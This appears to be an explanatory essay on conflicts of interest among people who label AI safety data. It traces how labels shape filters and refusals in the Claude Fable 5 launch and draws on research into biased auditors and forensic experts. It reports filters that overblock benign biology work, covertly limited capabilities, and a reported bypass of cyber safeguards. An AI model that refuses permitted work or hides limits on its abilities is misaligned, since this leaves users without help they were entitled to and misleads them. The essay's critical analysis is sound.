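# Conflicts of interest among the people who label AI safety feedback

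## How a safety label becomes a block, and who has a stake in it

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, pay people called labelers to judge which requests and answers are harmful. A safety label is the recorded judgment of whether a request or an answer breaks a safety rule. Developers use these labels to train and test safeguards, which can be refusals trained into the model or separate filters that block requests or answers. Some labelers are employees, some are contractors or outside experts, and many work for vendors, firms that hire labelers and sell their work to developers. Their pay usually comes, directly or indirectly, from a company that gains or loses depending on what the safeguards block.

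That is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a second interest could unduly influence a judgment owed to someone else. Researchers have studied such conflicts for decades among doctors, auditors and inspectors, but hardly at all among safety labelers. The way to find these conflicts is to follow a label through the process, because people with different stakes handle it at different points.

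### From rule to block

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra filters for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and a few other subjects, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the pair. When one of these filters fires in the Claude apps, a weaker model normally answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 work the same way.

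Suppose a pharmacology student asks Fable 5 how to isolate the parts of a snake venom that lower blood pressure. It can be unclear whether such a request is meant for medicine or for harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

A block starts with the labelling rules, the written instructions on what counts as a violation. Anthropic calls the rules behind its filters a "constitution". In June the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, so the rules would have blocked the venom question without anyone having to make a judgment. Over the following weeks staff rewrote the rules to add detailed exemptions for benign uses, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. Since August, questions about biology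 in an educational context are supposed to pass. But Anthropic still blocks dual-use subjects, those that serve both good and bad ends, and toxicology is still on that list. The student's question is both educational and about toxicology, so somebody has to decide which part of the rules governs it.

That decision is the label. On clear items, the rules determine the answer, and almost any attentive labeler will give the same one. The rules don't fully settle the venom question, so the labeler has to use their own judgment, which a second interest can influence.

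Labels then become training data. For biology, Anthropic built new training data from the rewritten rules and retrained the filter on it. For cyberattacks, according to the Anthropic system card, the company collected exchanges that broke the rules, augmented them to imitate jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a safeguard), and kept adding attacks generated by automated tools. If an altered copy keeps the original's label, which is the natural way to do it, one mistaken label can enter the training set many times.

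A trained refusal, by contrast, usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) describes the simplest version in four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. People rank possible answers by a criterion such as harmfulness. The developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same answer, then trains a second system, the reward model, to predict how people would score any answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody can inspect the resulting model and find where it learned to refuse the venom question, so a bad label is harder to trace than in a filter.

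A filter typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff above which it blocks a request, without any labeler taking part. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it sets its filters to fire on some requests that "we know are likely benign". It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. So a filter can be trained correctly on the student's question, with the correct label of "no violation", and still block it. Anthropic again chose a wider margin against cyberattacks for Fable 5.1, because that model was more capable, though it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

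The safety checks run within moments of a request arriving. For cyberattacks, a detector that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from both determine whether the request is blocked. For biology, the student sees a notice that the model has switched, and Claude Opus 5 answers.

The August revision of the biology filter cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company attributes the drop to the new filter being better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and says it checked that the filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. It didn't publish the rate at which harmful requests get through, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from a more lenient standard.

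### Two errors and who pays for them

A labeler can miss a harm, by labelling harmful material as acceptable, or make a wrongful block, by labelling acceptable material as harmful. The same terms apply to the mistakes a safeguard makes after training, although a developer may intend some wrongful blocks, as with the safety margin.

Missed harms fall mostly on people who never used the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen. They had no say in the rule, usually won't know that an AI system helped, and can't send feedback. The developer faces consequences only if someone traces the harm back to its product or shows publicly that it could happen.

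Wrongful blocks harm users and the people who might have benefited from their work. Anthropic concedes that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organizations that could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or routed them to the weaker one. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company also charges for requests in certain categories, including biology, that it blocks before producing any output. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that it makes the fewest false blocks in these categories. Users who are wrongly blocked there still pay, though they receive no output.

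Users know when they have been blocked, and Anthropic invites them to complain and uses their reports to narrow the filters. Reports that something harmful got through depend on researchers who go looking for it. They are rare but can have serious consequences. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored general access to Fable 5 only on July 1. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could produce the same results as those in the Amazon report. It still trained a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anyone at the company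 who had to judge a borderline cyber request that July knew that one publicized miss had led to the suspension of both models.

### What counts as a conflict

The standard definitions of a conflict of interest come from medicine. In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes his definition in full. Thompson's primary interests included a patient's welfare and the validity of research, and his example of a secondary interest was financial gain. The Institute of Medicine drew on his definition in its 2009 report, but required only that the circumstances create "a risk" of undue influence.

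This small change matters to anyone who sets up labeling because, under the 2009 wording, a conflict is a fact about the situation. They can establish it by looking at who pays whom, without showing that anyone judged badly. A labeler with a conflict may still label perfectly. The secondary interest need not be disreputable or financial. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, a guide that quotes the same report, lists professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends or colleagues among secondary interests. A safety manager's wish not to be the person who approved a disastrous answer also belongs on that list.

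Carelessness differs from a conflict of interest. A labeler who stops reading after the first line will let some harms through and flag some harmless questions, without favoring either error. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the work. The contractors had an interest in finishing quickly, so carelessness and conflict of interest can overlap, but nothing suggests that they were trying to please OpenAI about the limits of acceptable content.

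Honest disagreement about values is different from both carelessness and a conflict of interest. One toxicologist thinks venom separation is textbook material, while another thinks no stranger should get step-by-step help with it. Neither has a stake in Anthropic's revenue, and they would still disagree if an independent body paid them both. An organization that mistakes one of these problems for another will spend money on the wrong remedy. Better supervision helps with carelessness, a more explicit rule or a fairer way of settling disputes helps with disagreement, and a conflict of interest calls for a change in who pays, who selects or who decides.

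All of this assumes that we know whose interest is primary. For a doctor it is the patient's, but for a labeler it is unclear. The answer depends on what a labeler is for, a question the philosopher in Coyne raises. He distinguishes three accounts.

On the extension account, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A good labeler answers as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any label they disagree with, because the labels are meant to reflect their view. OpenAI's researchers took this position openly in 2022, writing of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences". They applied a soft cutoff to applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

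On the evidence account, labelers supply independent evidence, for example that an answer would help a poisoner or that most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore such evidence because they dislike it are irrational. Coyne reads a 2022 Anthropic study this way because the company let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

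On the authority account, labelers' judgments carry weight because of who the labelers are. When a developer has agreed to defer to a random or representative group of the public, that group acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Its verdict gives the developer a reason to act even where no correct answer exists.

A developer may want fewer blocks, and a labeler who knows this may pass the venom question for that reason. If labelers are there to extend the designers' judgment, this labeler has done the job. Any remaining conflict comes from the labeler's interest in speed or pay, or from a clash within the company between the written policy and the quarter's sales target. If labelers are there to give evidence, the labeler has corrupted the evidence, and choosing labelers who agree with the company corrupts it before labeling begins. If labelers hold authority on the public's behalf,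 this one has betrayed the public. On that last account, though, a labeler's personal stake as a citizen, such as having a sick child and wanting drug research to move faster, doesn't contaminate the label, because bringing such interests is part of a representative's role.

Coyne recommends choosing an account by whether the question has a standard that holds independently of anyone's opinion. If it does, as with a drug dose, he recommends the evidence account unless the designers have special expertise of their own. If it doesn't, and reasonable people persistently disagree, he allows extension or authority. By that test, a single safety label often mixes two kinds of question. Whether the venom answer would give real help to someone who wants to hurt people is a question of fact, so the labeler should judge it independently. How many students it is worth turning away to stop one such person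 has no independent standard, so a developer may answer it alone or ask the public. Coyne recommends splitting annotation along lines like these, with separate procedures for each part. The case for doing this in safety work looks strong, because when a labeler records likely harm separately from the policy verdict, others can see where the company's preferences came in.

Coyne grants the objection that if a developer sincerely wants its labelers to track real harm, extending the designers' judgment and giving independent evidence are the same. But he points out that such a developer must choose labelers for their ability to detect harm, not their likeness to the designers. If a company publicly claims that its labelers judge independently while dropping those who disagree with it, he calls this responsibility laundering, because blame for bad outputs seems to pass to the labelers although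 the designers kept control.

### Who pushes which way

Commercial interest can favor wrongful blocks as well as missed harms, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic writes that holding the model back until its filters were more precise would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Broad blocking let the product ship without that delay, so the wish to launch early favored wrongful blocks in June. By August, user complaints and an unserved market in biology had created pressure to block less.

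The table sets out the stakes of the four parties closest to a label. The directions are inferences from each party's position, not measurements.

| Party | What it stands to gain or lose | Push toward missed harms | Push toward wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Usage, revenue, launch dates, customer complaints | Each block interrupts a paying user | Broad blocks let a capable model launch sooner; some blocks also hinder competitors |
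| Safety staff | Blame for an incident, standing in the company, salary and shares | Reluctance to be the people who delay a launch or spoil a product | An incident has a culprit, while a thousand needless refusals have none |
| Vendor | Contract renewal, volume, the customer's acceptance of the work | A customer that complains about overblocking | A customer that complains about misses |
| Labeler | Pay, continued access to work, scores | Passing an item is quicker than justifying a flag, or the scorer favors leniency | Flagging is the safe answer when the penalty for a miss is heavier |

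The vendor and the labeler favor whatever the customer appears to want, so they amplify whichever interest is strongest at the time among the people they work for. A customer may also own part of the vendor. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, whose clients included Meta's rivals. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists loss of access to work, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among workers' chief complaints. A worker who doesn't know how the score is computed, and who can lose the job over it, has good reason to guess what the customer wants.

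The product team's interest in hindering competitors is built into the rules, which labelers can't change. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic said that such work risked speeding up other developers whose own safeguards might be weaker, and noted in the same passage that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service. The restriction was invisible at first, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days Anthropic made the fallback visible. In an apology reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that invisible safeguards could be narrower and so cause very few false alarms, but called the choice "the wrong tradeoff".

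None of this proves a commercial motive, and the safety argument is serious. But when a labeler has to apply such a rule to a request about distributed training infrastructure, the same label protects both the public and the employer's market, and even an honest labeler can't separate the two effects.

### Why a lean is worse than noise

Developers often give one item to several labelers and take the majority verdict. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and the majority of a larger panel is right more often still.

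Take five labelers who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

Five mediocre judges make one good one. Now suppose that the labelers share a lean, meaning error that runs more in one direction than the other. They have all absorbed the idea that the company dislikes blocks, and on borderline harmful items each is right only 45% of the time. The same sum gives:

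10 × 0.45³ × 0.55² + 5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵ = 0.276 + 0.113 + 0.018 ≈ 0.41

A panel of labelers who share a lean is worse than any one of its members. Out of 1,000 borderline harmful items, a single leaning labeler would pass 550, and five of them voting by majority would pass about 593. Labelers without the lean would pass about 58 by majority vote. Adding more leaning labelers makes the panel less accurate. With eleven, the majority is right 37% of the time, compared with 99% for eleven labelers without the lean.

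The 45% is an assumption to illustrate the arithmetic. The result depends on whether the figure is above or below one half, and when the items are hard, even a modest lean can push it across. This can happen without labelers talking to each other. They read the same rules, take the same corrections and look to the same customer for the next contract, so the developer can influence them all even if they work independently of one another.

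An overall accuracy score can hide this. If borderline harmful items make up a tenth of the work and the leaning labelers are right 90% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is 85.5%, higher than the honest panel's 80%. Agreement between labelers is no more reliable, because two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, the same rate as two people who are each right 20% of the time.

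Training makes the difference larger. Random mistakes in a large set of labels mostly cancel out, but the filter learns a consistent lean because it is trained to find patterns in the labels. Moving the cutoff afterwards is a crude remedy. A stricter cutoff will catch some of the harmful items that the filter was trained to pass, but it will also block more of everything else.

### How little developers disclose

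Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given label ever reaches a model. Google made one of the few statements on this in December 2024, after a report that it had told contract raters of its Gemini model not to skip prompts outside their expertise. It said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*).

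The word "directly" matters because a rating that only measures a system can still determine whether a new version ships. A bias in the ratings would then skew that decision without any label entering the training data. In Google's search engine, a different product with different raters, about 16,000 contract raters produce scores that are used both to test and to train rankings, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). Google's statement neither describes nor rules out a similar indirect path for Gemini.

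Even the size of the workforce is uncertain. The Nation (2025) found no public count of Google's contractors and gave one estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten firms. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, but its section on crowd workers is one paragraph. It confirms that workers hired through outside platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" and then discusses fair pay and workplace standards. In describing how it trained the cyber filter, the company writes that it "sourced a dataset of violative cyber exchanges" but does not say who judged them violative, what instructions they followed, or who paid for the judgment.

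## Judge how strongly an employer's wishes sway an honest assessor

The example assumed that labelers who had absorbed the company's dislike of blocks were right on 45% of borderline harmful items. Psychologists and economists have measured how strongly employers actually sway other assessors, including auditors, forensic psychologists and credit analysts. On average, these assessors favor whoever hired them, sometimes even when they would earn more by being honest. The size of this bias varies a lot, and it tends to be larger when a question leaves more room for judgment.

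### Auditors who worked for the company or for an investor

In the experiment closest to safety labelling, professionals gave yes-or-no rulings under written rules that didn't settle the case. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five short accounting problems to 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. In one problem, a company paid $200 million for a football team whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $12 million. It recorded the whole $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset on its balance sheet, although the team was losing about $5 million a year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Each auditor said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what figure they would have used themselves.

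Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor (p = .037, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). The auditors' own figures also favored the company slightly when it was the client, but that result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = .081). The F statistic printed beside it, 4.07, would imply a p value just under .05. The group averages fit a smaller F, so the F statistic is probably misprinted and the result is non-significant, as reported.

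The effect was modest, at eight percentage points, but the pressure on the auditors was weak. The cases were hypothetical, and nobody had a fee at stake or had to defend an answer to a client. The auditors were also on their guard. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the experiment left out the threat of a lawsuit, which might restrain a real auditor, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

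Majority voting can amplify a small bias toward the employer's wishes. If labelers with no stake each catch 55% of borderline harmful items, a majority vote of five catches 59%. If bias lowers each labeler's rate to 47%, the majority catches 44%. An eight-point drop for each labeler becomes a fifteen-point drop for the group.

### Agents with a reason to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman ran two further experiments that help show whether the auditors believed their rulings or were giving the client what it wanted. In the first, 112 paid volunteers worked on the sale of a fictitious company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. Each agent first gave the buyer or seller they represented a public report, in which taking sides was part of the job. Each agent then wrote down a private valuation that only the experimenters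 would see, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

Agents who had only been shading the numbers for a client had every reason to stop at that point. Yet the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They also judged their own accuracy poorly. When the experimenters offered to double the bonus for anyone willing to bet on coming within $1.5 million, agents with accurate figures were no more likely to take the bet than agents with bad ones. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but they averaged $4.2 million below the experts. Asked how far their role had biased them, agents on both sides averaged 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, so they sensed some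 influence but underestimated it and couldn't correct for it.

The experimenters also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the outcome, and some a low base fee plus whatever future business the principal chose to award. The private valuations did not differ significantly between the schemes, and Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman conclude that loyalty to a partisan moved agents more than money did. The evidence for this is weak, because the 56 agents were spread over three schemes and two sides. That left nine or ten people in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect of pay. It is safer to conclude only that a flat fee didn't prevent bias, since agents who received one still favored their principals despite gaining nothing by it. Paying labelers by the hour may therefore not solve the problem.

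The hope of future work did affect the public reports, though unexpectedly. Only 17% of the agents hoping for more business simply endorsed their principal's valuation, compared with about half of those on the other two schemes. The other 83% suggested changes, and two thirds of those changes moved the price further in the principal's favor. A vendor hoping for a renewal might likewise go beyond what its customer asked for.

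The last experiment kept the flat fee and varied how well agents knew their principals. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The gap appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness did not significantly change it. This time 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, and 25% were.

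Another possible explanation for both experiments' results is that the agents, who had already committed themselves in public, kept their private figures in line to avoid contradicting themselves. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure, and probably more. Labelers face it too, since someone who has already approved fifty questions about venom has a record to be consistent with.

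### Forensic experts with the same files

The auditors knew their cases were invented. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists into thinking the job was real. The experts received free training in two tools for assessing how dangerous sex offenders are. In return, they came back a few weeks later and scored case files for what they believed was a large legal proceeding. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with them, posing as a prosecutor to half and a defense attorney to the rest. The fee was $400, and the lawyer hinted at more paid work to come, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Only four participants guessed that the job was not real.

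Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores. The researchers express the gap as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of scores within a group:

d = (average for the prosecution − average for the defense) ÷ standard deviation

The largest effect size (d) was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no allegiance effect. The auditors' approval rates give a d of about 0.37, or 60% on the same measure.

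These are averages, and not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They also measure the gap between experts working for opposing sides. A developer's labelers have one employer, so the better comparison is between a partisan expert and a neutral one. That gap is half as large if the two sides are equally biased in opposite directions. The auditor results come closer to this comparison, because an outside investor mostly wants to know the truth.

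Prosecution experts gave higher scores than defense experts on both tools, but the gap was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) than on the Static-99R. The PCL-R requires the expert to judge personality traits, while the Static-99R is more structured and needs less subjective judgment. On the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on average. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, though ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Palo Alto University attributes the difference between the tools to the PCL-R's reliance on clinical inference.

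The same should happen with labels. An employer's wishes are less likely to sway a labeler who is asked "Does the answer name a dose?" than one who is asked "Would the answer meaningfully help a poisoner?" The quality of the evidence matters too. McAuliff and Arter gave 100 specialists in witness suggestibility a police interview from a simulated child abuse case and found that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is flawed, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*.

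Not every attempt to produce the effect has worked. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, had 159 psychologists and psychology students assess whether a child's account of abuse was credible. Each played the role of an expert hired by the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their final ratings did not differ significantly by side (p = .060), but the evidence they emphasized did, barely (p = .047). Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier teams that used the same letters from fictitious lawyers. One team found allegiance and the other did not. Their own sample fell short of the 206 people they had planned for, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Still, the largest figure from Murrie and colleagues is a poor guide to the typical case.

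Experts may also be biased before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defense in capital cases and more likely to refuse such cases altogether. Murrie and colleagues ruled out this self-selection in their experiment by assigning experts to sides at random. An AI developer doesn't assign its labelers at random, so people who dislike its policies may never apply, and those who stay may be biased toward the company without any pressure from it.

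### Two teams in one credit rating agency

Some of the strongest evidence from a working business concerns the collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) at the center of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank sells to investors in slices, some safer than others. At one of the three leading rating agencies, a ratings team graded each new CDO while dealing with the bank that was selling it. A separate surveillance team, which had no sale to close, then monitored the CDO. Both teams used the same computer model, but each entered its own estimates of how sound the assets were and how likely they were to default together.

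*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang) compared the teams' estimates for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007. The surveillance team rated the underlying assets at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. Its estimate of how strongly defaults would move together was about 15% higher on average. In the model, these changes raised the estimated risk by about 5%.

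That was enough to matter because many of the slices sat close to a threshold. On the surveillance team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one slice with the top grade, AAA, that failed the agency's own test for that grade. The agency does not seem to have acted on the warning. Later downgrades supported the surveillance team's view, since AAA slices tended to fall further the more the team had raised the estimate of joint defaults.

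Nobody assigned analysts to the two teams at random, so other differences between the teams could explain the gap. The surveillance team also wrote its reports up to six months later, when the pools or the market could have changed. Griffin and Tang checked for both and still found the gap in pools that were nearly complete at the first rating and in the years before 2007. The surveillance analysts could have been better at the job, although the common view in the industry was that the ratings analysts had higher pay and more staff. A conflict of interest explains the pattern best, but the evidence for cause and effect is weaker than in an experiment.

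### Lying and honest self-persuasion

Economists have usually treated a biased assessment as a choice, in which the assessor knows the right answer, weighs the fee against the risk of getting caught, and gives the wrong one. Psychologists more often explain it by motivated reasoning, in which people who want a certain conclusion scrutinize the evidence for it less and sincerely believe they are being fair. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe a gradual form of this called "moral seduction", in which pressures build up without most professionals noticing.

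The private valuations are the best evidence for the second explanation, because a calculating agent would have given an honest figure in private and collected the bonus. The forensic experts' answers also fit it. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, those in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. But people also lie, as in experiments reviewed in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), where many advisers gave figures outside a range that they knew contained the true value. The rating agency's records are consistent with either explanation.

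A manager can deter deliberate bias by catching and punishing it, because a labeler who knowingly passes a harmful answer to please a customer will stop once the expected penalty exceeds the reward. Punishment is much less effective against unconscious bias, because the labeler isn't aware of it. Reminders to be objective don't help much for the same reason. More structured reasoning may not help either. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants list the evidence in a matrix and test it against three rival hypotheses, a method that intelligence analysts use, and it made no significant difference to the ratings or the choice of evidence.

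Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman conclude that removing partisan ties may be the only way to remove the conflict. Their results don't quite establish that, because the reward for accuracy was $3 and the agents got no feedback that might have taught them how far off they were. Other researchers argue that the threat of lawsuits could balance an auditor's wish to please the client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman doubt it, because the client's displeasure is immediate and certain while a lawsuit is remote.

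Two kinds of remedy make sense on either account, so someone setting up labeling doesn't have to settle the dispute. One is to change who chooses and pays the assessor, which researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The other is to leave less to the assessor's judgment. Penalties are still worth having for labelers who cheat, but a clean disciplinary record is poor evidence that the labels are unbiased.

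### Why disclosing a conflict may not help

The easiest remedy is to disclose the conflict without removing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with a guessing game in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of jars of coins. The advisers had better information, and those with a conflict earned more when the other person guessed too high. Disclosing the conflict made the advisers exaggerate more. The people they advised discounted the advice, but by far too little, and ended up worse off than with no disclosure.

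Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel that a warning has released them from some of their duty, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate on purpose, expecting the listener to discount what they say.

Professionals can react the same way. *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* (Jamal, Marshall and Tan, 2016) describes an experiment with experienced valuers. When the conflict favored the current client, disclosing it increased the valuers' bias toward that client. When the conflict went against the client, the valuers still shifted toward the client, as if to prove their loyalty, and disclosure made no further difference. A labeler whose employer wants fewer blocks faces the first kind of conflict.

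*Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) reports an experiment in which disclosure did better. Investors could refuse to invest, and some could also pay to have a bad adviser punished. Disclosure alone didn't reduce bias enough, but disclosure combined with the threat of punishment reduced it markedly. Cain and Banker object that this worked because the experimental system could identify false advice and punished it automatically. In medicine, they argue, a biased doctor can usually defend the choice as reasonable, and may believe the defense. The same is true of a labeler judging a borderline safety question. A developer can prove a labeler wrong on an item with an agreed answer, but the venom question doesn't have one.

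Disclosure also works only if someone can discount the advice, and training a filter involves no such person. Stating in a system card that employees supplied the labels doesn't change the filter unless an engineer reweights or replaces those labels. Developers should still publish who labelled what and who paid, because outsiders need that information to check for bias, but they shouldn't treat the disclosure as a correction.

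### How much of this applies to labelers

Auditors and forensic experts know whose side they are on, but many labelers who work through vendors don't know which developer will use their labels, or for what. This may protect them from bias, and the last of Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments offers some support. Agents who never met their principals gave private valuations that leaned toward their side by $1.39 million on average, compared with $3.52 million for the other agents.

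The support is weak. A gap that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and the planned test of whether closeness changed the lean found no significant effect (p = .30). If a third of the 56 agents were anonymous, the true lean in that group could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about $3.5 million, the same as everyone else's. These agents also still knew whether they worked for the buyer or the seller, and so whether their client wanted a low or a high price. A labeler who has never heard the developer's name can similarly infer what the developer wants from the labeling rules, or from which of their labels are corrected. Hiding the developer's name is easy and probably worth doing, but it won't help much if the corrections all push labels in the same direction.

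A forensic expert spends hours on one offender after talking with the lawyer, while a labeler may judge hundreds of items with no advocate present. This should weaken any sense of being on a team. But a labeler usually has no professional code or license to protect, and no opposing expert will challenge the label.

The auditors are the best guide for planning because they also gave yes-or-no rulings on questions the rules didn't settle. A reasonable working assumption is a lean of five to ten percentage points on borderline items and almost none on items the rules clearly settle. This extrapolates from another profession, and the direction of the lean depends on what the employer wants at the time. A developer could measure the lean among its own labelers by giving the same borderline items to two random groups and telling one that the product team is paying and the other that an outside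 body is.

Employees are a harder case because they know which company they work for, may own its shares, and often know the launch date. The staff who write the labelling rules and settle disputed items need to know all this to do their jobs, so hiding the client from them isn't possible. Their judgments also affect far more labels than any one contractor's.

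## Write labelling rules that product goals do not quietly decide

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are borderline. If labelers lean eight percentage points toward their employer's wishes on those 100, about eight labels change. But if one clause in the labelling rules covers 30 of the 1,000 items, whoever wrote it has decided all 30, and labelers who work more carefully will reproduce that decision more faithfully.

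Product goals can therefore influence a safeguard more through the rules than through anything else, and the usual quality checks don't detect this influence. Majority votes and test items, which have known answers and are mixed into the work, both help against labelers who misread a rule. But the known answers come from the same rules, so if a clause is bad, a team can agree on every item it covers, get a perfect score and be wrong each time.

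### How labelers defer to the client

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied where the meaning of a label comes from. They spent time in 2019 at two image-labeling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and analyzed 24 interviews with labelers, managers and engineers. Their central finding, which they called "imposition of meaning", was that when people disagreed about what an image showed, the client's view could settle the matter from the top down. They also recorded cases where teams reached agreement among themselves and where labelers resisted.

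The people applying a rule may know little about its purpose, as one project in Sofia shows. A Spanish client wanted labelers to outline the damage in photographs of cars and classify its type and severity. The founder of the firm thought the client was building an app for insurers, but wasn't sure. Ali, who chose the labelers, briefed them, answered their questions and reviewed their work every day, didn't know what the labels were for. He hadn't asked, because clients' instructions normally contained "all we need". The client had also supplied the software, in which labelers picked the damaged part from a fixed list. A fixed list also enforces the rules, because a labeler who thinks none of the options fits may have nowhere to record that.

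Nobody in that project had to judge whether an answer could hurt someone, and people may resist more when a rule offends them. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang also chose firms with clear hierarchies that hire from poor and vulnerable groups, partly because they expected tensions over power to be more prominent there. A physician paid by a developer to judge medical answers may push back more than workers at those firms. Interviews also can't measure how often labelers defer. Still, most clients pay labelers to follow written instructions, and labelers should follow them if their role is to extend the designers' judgment. But this means nobody later in the process will fix a bad rule.

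### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

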